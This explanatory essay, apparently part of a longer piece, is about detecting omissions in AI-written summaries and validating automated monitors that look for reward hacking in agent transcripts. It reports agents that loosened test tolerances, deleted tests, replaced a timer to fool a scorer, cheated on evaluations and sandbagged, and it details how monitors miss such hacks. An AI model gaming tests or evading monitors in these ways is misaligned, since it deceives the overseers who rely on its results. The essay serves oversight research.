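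Yan and colleagues then gave a language model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses made its answers significantly more accurate, compared with 26 of 29 hypotheses from a method that works with a language model's internal activity. The test may be unfair to the summaries because they tend to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game, while the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. Still, the developers' ratings measured how promising the hypotheses seemed, and an overseer who reads only a persuasive summary can mostly judge just how promising it seems.

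### Losses before the first summary

Software usually has to extract text from files and split it into pieces before a model can summarise them. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, conclude that the most significant and least recoverable errors occur at this stage. They processed 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation on consumer protection online, some of them multi-page PDFs. If the software reads straight across a two-column page, it mixes up the sentences, and no later prompt can correct them.

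Their splitting step also filters out paragraphs that look like debris. Each paragraph gains points for its length and its share of letters, and loses points for digits. Bertaglia and colleagues found that this works well for ordinary prose but badly for tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements. It would work very badly on the team's transcripts, because a line that sets a tolerance to 0.01 is short and contains digits.

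They therefore advise checking a sample of documents by hand before running the whole pipeline, then spot-checking the passages that the filter excludes. Their software records every passage it skips, which makes the second check possible. For agent transcripts, a team could compare a few raw logs with exactly what the summariser receives, looking for shortened tool outputs and missing sub-agents. This should come before any work on prompts, since a better prompt can't recover text that the model never gets.

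### Quotations, inferences and the way back

Bertaglia and colleagues required the model to support every topic it extracted with at least one exact quotation. Software then compared all 20,951 quotations with their source paragraphs and matched 99.1% of them, leaving about 190 that the model may have made up. The software accepted near-identical wording, but an overseer should probably require exact matches, at least for code and numbers, where one character can matter.

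Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in the original, so the reader can concentrate on whether it supports the claim attached to it. Even a genuine quotation can fail to support the claim, or leave out a sentence that changes its meaning.

A summary should separate quotations from inferences. "All 212 tests passed" may be a line from the log, while "the bug is fixed" is a conclusion someone drew from it. If a summary mixes the two, the reader can't tell which part needs checking.

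*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a tool for reading long agent transcripts. One set of programs extracts recorded facts, such as token use and messages from human operators, without a language model. Another set uses language models to label what the agent was doing. The tool puts both on one timeline and links each label or event to the relevant turn in the transcript.

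Pilditch and colleagues tried the tool on an agent that produced a research paper with the help of 79 sub-agents. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the 13 million tokens. The tool's standard labels for sub-agents come from the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. A reader could be badly misled by taking "ran the tests" as a recorded fact when it is an assignment. The researchers also point out that a label can be wrong even when several models agree on it.

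Links are useful only while the original exists. Pilditch and colleagues advise keeping the source transcripts, along with the settings and stored results of the analysis, and warn that careless use of models risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Bertaglia and colleagues add that no stage should overwrite its input. Otherwise the team could not trace a missed hack to the stage that lost it.

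Sometimes only the original contains the evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often because their text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. That perfect score is unlikely to carry over to real transcripts, which are longer and messier, but a team that had kept only the replies could not have run the step-by-step check.

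### Room for the unexpected

A summariser limited to a fixed list of categories will force a new kind of fault into an old category or omit it. Bertaglia and colleagues gave their model seven topics and let it add others, and 11.4% of what it extracted fell outside the seven. The additions included age verification and censorship by payment companies. They also included many near-duplicates, so the researchers merged the 1,458 new labels into 224, partly by hand. Merging can bury a rare concern, so their dashboard shows the labels from before and after the merge.

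Anthropic's computer-use monitor had similar freedom. Its prompt listed potential harms but also told it to flag other clearly harmful behaviour. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

An "other" category for single actions may not be enough. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They extracted 13,873 actions from the summaries and matched them to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Every action fitted the catalogue, but this is weaker evidence of the catalogue's coverage than it seems, because they had chosen accounts with enough detail to map.

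The catalogue had no entry for what made the most dangerous attackers different. One espionage group, which received the maximum risk score of 100, stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence, largely without human direction. Guru and colleagues could not have found this by counting techniques, because the group used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. A summariser therefore needs a place to report something odd about a whole run or a group of accounts, even when each action looks familiar on its own.

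## Checking for what a report leaves out

A reviewer can check a summary by comparing each claim with the original. The reviewer will reach every false statement this way, but may miss an *omission* because the summary contains no claim about what was left out.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which list everything that counts as correct, and had language models review the keys. The models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check a wrong entry directly, but has to work out the key again to find a missing one. So reviewers will mostly delete wrong entries, and the errors left after review will tend to be omissions.

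### Finding missing lines with the original alongside

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests about the easiest version of this task. It gives a model a complete document and a copy with roughly a tenth of the lines deleted, and asks it to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 documents are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The benchmark scores answers by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others.

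The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and none scored above 40% on code changes. Three of the models also tried the reverse task, in which Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them. All three scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores for deletions were 57% lower on average. (The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and a line about Hogwarts stands out in a code change even without the original, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.)

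Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism in transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. To process a piece of text, a transformer compares it with a "key" for each other piece in its input and draws on the pieces whose keys match. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no key in the shortened copy, so the model has to search the original for a line with no counterpart.

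To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores rose by 42% on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 83%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also reveal how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to look up what stood between two known lines. An overseer can't add such markers, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

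Newer scores are much better for two of the three kinds of document. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI benchmarks, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on code changes, depending on the prompt. It found at least 93% of the missing code lines with either prompt, but its scores were low because it listed 13 or 26 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the researchers split the work into smaller batches and added checks on the output after the first run went badly.

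A few lines of ordinary code would also solve AbsenceBench, as Fu and colleagues point out. If a report is supposed to be a copy of the original, the overseer should use that code. But a summary rewords everything and is supposed to leave most of the original out, so a line-by-line comparison would flag nearly every line.

Current models still have difficulty noticing that something is missing when they have no original to compare with. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models noticed the absence in 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, although they answered correctly for at least 94% of the unedited ones. Human annotators noticed it in 98%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers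 kept only photographs that most annotators judged correctly. The researchers also gave the models a report from a simulated detector saying that it had not found the part. Even when the models received this report after a wrong answer and were asked to reconsider, they repeated 44% to 85% of their errors.

### Five hundred clinical notes with one known error each

The closest test of the overseer's problem comes from medicine, where AI scribes turn recorded consultations into notes for the patient's file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual automated check on these notes, in which a language model reads both the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

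They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Public collections contain reference notes written by clinicians, but each of the 98 they audited differed materially from its transcript. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and corrected the reference note to match it. They then paired corrected notes with copies that each contained a single error. They removed a fact from the copy in 298 of the 500 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

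Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three two-way choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered either yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once, or eight times with the results averaged.

The first measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its correct twin, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would get 0.5. The eight designs got 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

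An overseer must accept or flag each note without a correct version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes/no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the correct ones.

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap between omissions and other errors remained, although one design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the correct ones. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model or the reasoning caused the difference.

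People don't seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and documents were different, so this is only weak evidence about notes. It also gives no reason to think that a human reviewer will catch most omissions, since the physicians missed most of both.

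### Remedies that mostly produced more flags

Telling the judge to look for omissions can make it flag more texts without making it better at identifying which ones contain errors. Fox and colleagues show this with a set of 300 medical texts. Physicians had labelled an error in about half of them, though none of the errors was an omission. Adding an instruction to check completeness raised detection from 88% to 97%, but it also raised false alarms from 53% to 73%. At equal false-alarm rates, the two prompts detected the same share of errors.

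The results were similar for the clinical notes. Three changes each raised paired discrimination on omissions a little: asking for completeness, switching to scores, and averaging eight answers. Together they raised it only from 0.50 to 0.63.

Changing the prompt's wording helped in one case. The prompt for a judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in its product stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26% without increasing false alarms, though the judge still flagged 12% of correct notes.

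They also tried an automatic optimiser, which repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt based on the judge's mistakes. Its best rewrite of the strongest ordinary judge's prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on 47 held-out consultations.

One of the optimiser's prompts contained a good instruction to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The prompt performed badly at the time because the judge had no room to follow it.

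### Listing the facts and checking each one

Suppose the transcript of one of the team's hacked runs establishes five facts:

1. The task was to correct inaccurate results from a numerical routine.
2. At the start, 3 of the 212 tests failed.
3. The agent halved the routine's step size.
4. The agent loosened the tolerance in one test file from six correct digits to 1%.
5. In the final run, all 212 tests passed.

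The report reads: "The agent worked on a numerical routine that gave inaccurate results. Three of 212 tests failed at first. It halved the step size, and all 212 tests now pass."

A checker that goes through the report finds that every statement is true, but one that goes through the list finds facts 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the report and not fact 4. The second checker knows what to look for because it answers "does the report mention that the agent loosened a tolerance?" rather than the open question "is anything missing?"

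In Fox and colleagues' study, the checker worked much better when each fact's importance was graded beforehand and a note was flagged if any critical fact was absent than when notes were flagged for covering a low share of the facts. On one set of notes, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of omissions, while a coverage threshold with the same false-alarm rate caught 7.6%. Coverage in the example here is four out of five, but a real transcript contains more facts. The study's lists had about 38, so one missing fact hardly changed the share covered. Mean coverage was 95.3% for correct notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

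The grading is necessary because a good report leaves a lot out. A crude version listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that omitted one, which included 98.7% of the correct notes. Grades are hard to get right, though. Two models that graded the same details without written criteria agreed barely more than chance, and a written rubric improved agreement considerably.

Giving a judge the list helps much more if the judge has to give a separate verdict on each fact. An ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions was 0.57. It rose to 0.63 when the judge had the list but still gave a single overall score, and to 0.79 when it gave a verdict on each fact. With more reasoning, a judge giving a single score reached 0.67 without the list and 0.70 with it.

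### What the two versions catch and cost

Fox and colleagues built two working versions. In the first, one model call lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes doubtful facts and grades the rest, and a third looks for each fact in the note. The second is the optimiser's prompt, which does all of this in a single call and now has room to reason. The overseer flags any note that scores below a perfect 10.

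| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flags | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both versions miss most omissions. The false-alarm rates come from only 112 correct notes, of which the pipeline flagged 3 and the single call flagged 7. The cost comparison is based on one note per consultation. If several notes share a transcript, the pipeline can reuse its list, and the single call then costs about a third as much as the pipeline instead of a tenth.

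Which version is better depends partly on how many flags people can follow up. Suppose 100 of the team's 10,000 summaries omit a critical fact, and the rates in the table apply. The pipeline flags about 40 of the 100, along with 267 sound summaries, and the engineers can read all of those transcripts. The single call flags about 59 of the 100, along with 614 sound summaries. The engineers have time for only 500 transcripts, so they reach about 44 of the 59. The pipeline's advantage here is that its flags show what to look for, which may save more than the extra $4,000 or so it costs.

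The pipeline is poor at finding invented content. Its paired discrimination on added or altered facts was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call, because an invented fact doesn't remove any real fact from the note. A team using the pipeline needs a separate check for false statements.

Neither version's rates carried over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both on 261 notes from a census of three commercial scribes, *One note in three* (2026). The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those with no confirmed fault, and the single call flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the flagged notes with no confirmed fault may contain omissions that the census missed. After they reset the single call's threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those with no confirmed fault. They didn't try this with the pipeline. When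 the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named the right fact about three quarters of the time.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves. The pipeline also resembles the way they built the benchmark, so the benchmark could favour it. They offer two main replies. A much simpler fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model writing the list, did about as well on paired discrimination. And on ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which verdict came from which agreed with the pipeline every time, though the physician was also a co-author.

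### When the fact survives in the wrong place

Both versions fail when a note states a fact twice and loses only the main statement. In 57 of the tested pairs, a full restatement survived elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the single call flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate.

In 90% of the cases where the note still mentioned the information, the mention was under a different heading. The judges were arguably right, since the information is still there, but a doctor could miss it. A doctor who wants to know what the examination found will look under "examination", and may not see that the closing assessment refers to a finding removed from that section.

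The same thing could happen with a summary of an agent's run. Suppose the section on changes to tests doesn't mention the tolerance, but a remark at the end says that the results "agree within the new 1% tolerance". A checker that looks for fact 4 anywhere in the summary will find it, but an engineer who reads only the section on tests will miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, checking coverage section by section, so that a misplaced fact counts as missing from the section where it belongs.

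These cases also make benchmarks harder to build. About a third of the facts in the corrected notes appeared more than once, and 44% of the attempts to completely remove a fact failed verification, mostly because some trace of it remained or the note no longer read naturally. A team that plants omissions in its own summaries to test a checker should search for second mentions before treating a fact as removed.

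### Where the list comes from

The list of facts has to come from the original, because a list drawn from the report can contain only what the report mentions. Even a model that has both might follow the report's choice of facts. That is why the pipeline's first step is not given the note. But someone or something still has to read the whole transcript, and the list can have omissions of its own. If the model that wrote the summaries overlooks changes to single numbers, it may well overlook them again when it writes the list.

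In the clinical study, the extraction recovered 646 of 650 known facts from clean transcripts of consultations that the researchers had written themselves, counting only the lists that had passed an audit. It did worse on real recordings with garbled speech. In one such collection, a third of the lists still had material faults after a round of correction, and several changes to the method reduced this to 7%.

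When a simple rule defines what belongs on the list, such as "every numerical threshold that changed in a test file", it is safer to have a model write the rule as a program than to have it write out the list. Chen and colleagues gave models short lists of words and asked them to pick out, for example, all the words with a double letter. Even the largest model in the main group they tested reached an F1 of only 0.48 when it named the words directly, but models in that group scored about 0.99 when they wrote a program to select them. This approach does not extend to criteria like "everything a careful engineer would want to know", which no simple rule defines.

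In some fields, people know in advance what any sound report should contain, so a checker can use a fixed list. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a list of eleven items to check whether an economics paper supports its claims about cause and effect. Their system searches the paper for passages relevant to each item, and a model then judges whether the evidence is adequate. The system caught 8 of 11 planted flaws. In the three it missed, Zhang and colleagues had deleted the evidence, so the search found nothing and the system returned "unknown" instead of a warning. When they gave the model the full text for every item, it caught all 11.

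When a report leaves something out, an empty search result may be the only sign of the fault, so a checker shouldn't abstain because of one. But it also can't count every empty result as a fault. On 26 real papers, the system found no relevant passage for about 40% of the items, and the search probably missed some passages that were there.

A fixed list can also turn an omission into a false statement, which a checker with access to the transcript is much more likely to catch. For example, if every summary has to say whether the agent changed any test or numerical threshold, a summariser that overlooks the loosened tolerance will answer "no".

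## Testing an automated checker against direct reading

Fox and colleagues' two omission checkers behaved quite differently on real notes than on test notes, so a team can't rely on detection power measured in someone else's experiment. It has to measure its own checker's detection power by having people read some of the originals and comparing their verdicts with the checker's.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers from the British and American governments' AI institutes, the nonprofit evaluator METR and other organisations set out a procedure for this. For the team with the coding agents, it comes to roughly the following:

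1. Read some transcripts, long and short, from runs that passed and runs that failed.
2. Decide what the checker should look for, such as "the agent changed a test or a numerical threshold".
3. Write a rubric that defines each possible verdict and gives examples of what does and doesn't count.
4. Run the checker on a small batch, fix the obvious problems, then run it on everything.
5. Draw a validation set that covers every kind of verdict, including transcripts the checker did not flag.
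6. Have people label the set without seeing the checker's verdicts.
7. Compare the two and calculate detection power and the false-alarm rate.
8. Validate the checker again whenever the model behind it changes.

### Reading first

Reading a sample of transcripts directly can show what to search for in the rest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks, and its staff began by reading a sample of the failures. They noticed that some models were refusing the tasks, or trying for a while and then giving up. They then searched all the transcripts to find out how common this was. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message was a refusal. These runs had been counted as failures in the pass rate, though they are not evidence of whether the model could do the tasks.

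The worked example in *Seven simple steps* also concerns refusals. The researchers first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but the models refused in too many different ways, so they switched to a language model with a four-level rubric. On 400 labelled samples, this checker separated refusals from non-refusals almost perfectly. When the researchers reviewed the results, however, they found that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, which their definition of an indirect refusal did not cover. They widened the definition and compared the checker with the validation set again.

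Repeating the comparison on the same transcripts can show whether the new wording works, but it's a poor final measurement because the researchers wrote the wording with those transcripts in mind. The team should set aside some labelled transcripts until the rubric is finished. It should also expect a lower score on reward hacks than on refusals, which are usually much easier to recognise.

### CAISI's three reviewers

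*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a checker that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to find agents cheating on its evaluations. Three different language models read each transcript, along with the agent's score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for anything else. Each model reports the cheating it finds, with a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI's published results cover the cases where the average confidence was at least 5.

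Averaging the three reviewers' scores reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it may also make some hacks harder to detect. If a reviewer that detects nothing counts as zero, a hack that only one reviewer detects can average at most 3.3.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the staff refined the system. They started with deliberately overzealous reviewers, for example by asking them to flag every internet search. Then they read the flagged transcripts, tightened the rubric, and saved their own labels for later tests. Starting with too many flags is sensible because reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not misses. The staff also found that the reviewers were much more reliable when given the intended solution, because without it they had mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating.

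*BenchShield* (2026) tested a model that read the task description, the agent's transcript and the result, but had no record of how the grader arrived at the result. The model missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the sound ones, which is worse than chance. The test was small, but it suggests that a checker can do very badly without enough context, so it is probably better to give the checker more evidence before trying to improve its prompt.

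CAISI found that agents had solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and at least 0.1% of its logs for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

### 580 flags and 15 misses

Suppose validation shows that the team's checker detects 85% of hacked runs, with the same 5% false-alarm rate as before. It then flags 580 of the 10,000 transcripts, of which 85 (about 15%) are hacked and 495 are honest. It misses the other 15 hacked runs.

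The same checker would look far better on a balanced test set. Given 500 hacked and 500 honest runs, it would flag 425 of the hacked ones and 25 of the honest ones, so 94% of its flags would be right. Its detection power and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, so those are the numbers to carry over to the real batch, provided the runs are similar. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less useful, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99% on the real batch, compared with the checker's 94.9%.

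If hacks were as rare as the cheating CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, 10 of the 10,000 runs would contain hacks. The checker would flag about 508 transcripts, and fewer than 2% of those flags would be correct.

The 15 misses are hard to find because they lie among 9,420 unflagged transcripts. If the team splits its 500 readings evenly between flagged and unflagged transcripts, it will probably find about 37 hacked runs among the flagged ones, but there is about a two-in-three chance that it finds none among the unflagged ones. Finding none would not show that the checker misses nothing, because a sample of 250 could contain no hacks even if 1% of the unflagged runs were hacked. That rate would mean 94 missed hacks and a detection power below 50%.

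If the team does find one hacked run among the 250, it has to count it as about 38, because it read only one in 38 of the unflagged transcripts. Its estimate of detection power is then about 69%. Someone who forgot this and simply divided 37 by 38 would report 97%. (Both are some way from the true 85%, which shows how little one rare find can settle.)

Reading what a checker has passed is more informative when faults are common. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Korean multiple-choice questions and audit them against eleven criteria. Human annotators then examined 301 questions that had passed every criterion, and 49, about one in six, failed. The test was strict, since a question failed if any annotator had a doubt on any of five points. The pipeline also kept only questions that a weaker model had answered wrongly, which may have favoured defective ones,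 because a sensible answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Kim and colleagues' result gives the share of passed questions that have a defect. To calculate the auditor's detection power, they would also need to know how many of the rejected questions were really defective.

### METR's hand-reviewed transcripts

To measure detection power precisely, a team needs many transcripts that it already knows are faulty. In October 2025, METR released such a collection, MALT, which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and judged 1,014 benign. The other 1,676 showed behaviour that could distort an evaluation, such as reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

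METR used the reviewed transcripts to test monitors, which are language models given a fairly simple prompt. A monitor reads a transcript in chunks, each accompanied by the first five messages for context, and gives a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward-hacking runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs.

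METR has several reservations about these numbers. In most of the faulty runs, agents sandbagged because METR had told them to, and another model then edited their written reasoning to remove references to the instructions. METR says the resulting behaviour is often obvious, and that it found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging. It also warns that some sandbagging may leave no trace in any single transcript. It considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

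The 103 natural examples of reward hacking may make the monitors look better than they are for another reason. METR found the examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then checked them by hand. A hack that produced an ordinary score and used none of the keywords was less likely to get into the dataset, and may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

The monitors missed some blatant cases too. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a piece of code replaced the clock instead, so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in its code described this as a way to "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with timers.

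*Seven simple steps* recommends including cases close to the threshold in the validation set, which are useful for finding unclear rules in the rubric. But a hack with a score of 0 is as far from the threshold as possible, so the team also needs to include transcripts that the checker scored 0.

The team shouldn't assume that unread transcripts are honest, either. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed benign without careful review are mislabelled. If the team treated all of them as honest, a perfect checker for MALT's behaviours would appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of them.

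### Newer monitors, and why a new model needs a new test

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive models on examples from six collections, including MALT. The best model gave a hacked example a higher score than a clean one about 96% of the time. But on the two collections of long transcripts with tool use, the four strongest models with results on every collection were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and their detection power was 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differ in subject, labelling and types of hack, so we can't attribute the whole gap to length or tools. Still, the two long-transcript collections are the closest to what the team has to read.

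*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger models a harder task. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing at least one hack. The monitor has to identify which commands belong to the hack, and in a typical transcript only one of 264 does. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. Because every transcript contains a hack, these figures don't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm on an honest run.

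A fairly easy improvement the team could try is showing its checker several attempts at the same task so that it can compare them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it saw them alongside others.

Replacing the model can change both error rates even if the prompt and threshold stay the same. In Quan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2% of the clean examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% at the same threshold. On the team's 9,900 honest transcripts, that would mean about 220 false alarms with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and about 3,500 with GPT-5 Nano.

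Part of the reason is that models use the scale differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each judge model in each environment, chosen to give 5% false alarms on held-out examples. This limits the workload, but the team still has to measure detection power again at the new threshold.

The checker also needs a new test when its input changes. When Quan and colleagues had one model pick out suspicious excerpts and then judge them, it ranked hacked examples above clean ones about 96% of the time. When a weaker model picked the excerpts for the same judge, the figure fell to 88%. A team that stores its human labels, as CAISI does, can repeat such tests without reading everything again.

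### The same notes under two instructions

People who read the original still have to decide what counts as a fault. *One note in three*, the census of three commercial AI scribes, gives a good measure of how much this decision matters. In 565 notes, a language model flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review. A panel of models then checked each one against the note and the transcript. The panel was told to reject any error if it could defend doing so, and it upheld 618.

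The researchers then had one of the panel's models again review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes. They changed only the instruction, so that the model now judged whether a reasonable reviewer would want each error corrected before the note entered the patient's record.

| Instruction and reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, first model | 9.3% | 27.8% |
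| Strict, model from another company | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Lenient, first model | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The "one note in three" of the title holds only under a strict standard. Under the lenient one, nearly every note contains an error, and two of the three scribes also swap places when ranked by the share of their proposed errors that the reviewer upholds. The researchers consider neither rate the true one. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates will therefore learn little unless both vendors used the same instructions and the same model.

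The same applies to one team's measurements over time. If the checker's instructions change from "flag anything a careful engineer would question" to "flag clear cheating", the measured rate of hacking will drop even if the agents behave as before.

Human labels don't automatically settle which standard is right. A physician who co-wrote the study judged 30 proposed errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. The physician accepted 20 of the 21 that the panel had upheld, but also all nine that it had rejected. An independent clinician accepted all 16 items in a separate sample, including four that the panel had rejected. Both clinicians may have had a more lenient standard than the panel. They may also have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check, which the study can't rule out. A validation set should include some items that are definitely sound, so that the team can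 see whether its readers ever reject a proposed error.

Readers also disagree with each other. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looks for agents that passed benchmark tasks without legitimately solving them. Two researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31, and the automated judge matched them on all 31. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with people 95% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of matching all 31. The eight disputed transcripts were probably the hardest, so a team should report the checker's verdicts on such cases separately instead of dropping them.

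### What planted errors can measure

When natural faults are rare, the team can use *planted errors*, which are known faults inserted to test whether a check finds them. The team could take 40 transcripts that its engineers have read and found honest, edit 20 to include a deleted test and the other 20 to include a loosened tolerance, and run the checker on both the original and edited versions. Because the engineers know what they changed, they can calculate detection power for each type of fault. The team can also use the edited transcripts as the known hacks for tracing losses stage by stage.

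Twenty examples of each type will reveal a blind spot but won't measure detection power precisely. If the checker finds 17 of the 20 deleted tests, its true detection power for deleted tests could be from about 62% to 97%.

Li and colleagues planted the hacks in 128 of HackBench's 169 transcripts, because agents told not to hack rarely did, and those that did used only a few methods. A model inserted commands for one of eight types of hack into a real transcript. It then rewrote any later output that the new commands would have affected. Without this step, an agent might appear to create a file that is missing from the next directory listing, and a monitor could notice the contradiction without understanding the hack.

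Planted errors may still overstate a checker's accuracy. The test can only cover faults that someone has thought of. The inserted text may also differ in style from the text around it. To check for this, the team could use the same method to insert harmless commands into other honest transcripts. If the checker flags those too, it is reacting to the editing.

A planted fault may also lack the history of a real one. An agent that loosens a tolerance has often spent an hour failing to meet it, and may have written several plausible paragraphs about why six digits were unnecessary. Those paragraphs could well lead a checker to accept the change. If an engineer plants the fault by changing the number in a transcript of otherwise honest work, the transcript contains no such justification.

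Someone who tries hard to hide a planted fault can make it subtler than most natural ones, so a checker's detection rate on planted faults isn't a strict upper limit on its rate for natural ones. But low scores are generally more informative than high ones. A checker that misses crude planted hacks will probably miss similar real ones, whereas one that catches them all may still fail on real transcripts.

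### When a model supplies the answers

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a model to produce or screen them. Validating the checker against these labels becomes circular if that model makes the same mistakes as the checker.

Suppose a team has 80 hacked runs with deleted or rewritten tests and 20 with loosened tolerances. A labelling model labels the 80 as hacked but the 20 as honest, and the team uses these labels to compare two checkers. Both checkers flag 76 of the 80. Checker A, which is built on a model similar to the labelling model, flags none of the 20, while Checker B flags 19.

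| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection power according to the model's labels | 95% | 95% |
| Actual detection power | 76% | 95% |
| Correct flags that the labels count as false alarms | 0 | 19 |

If the two checkers are otherwise equal, the team will choose A, since B appears to raise more false alarms. The labels omit the errors that A misses, so A loses no marks for missing them and B's correct flags are counted as false alarms.

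Even careful studies are often partly circular. Four of the eight models that Li and colleagues tested on HackBench had also helped to build it. One planted the hacks, two audited them, and a fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, screened transcripts for natural hacks, though people also audited the results. This doesn't seem to have given the four much of an advantage. The top two models hadn't helped to build the benchmark (although the winner, Claude Opus 5, is a successor of one of the auditing models), and the model that planted the hacks came last. The screening is more of a concern, because any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked never became a candidate for the benchmark, so no model could lose points for missing it.

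In Kim and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the questions, audited them and revised the ones that failed. Without the human annotators, the 49 questions they rejected would have counted as sound. The study doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more of them.

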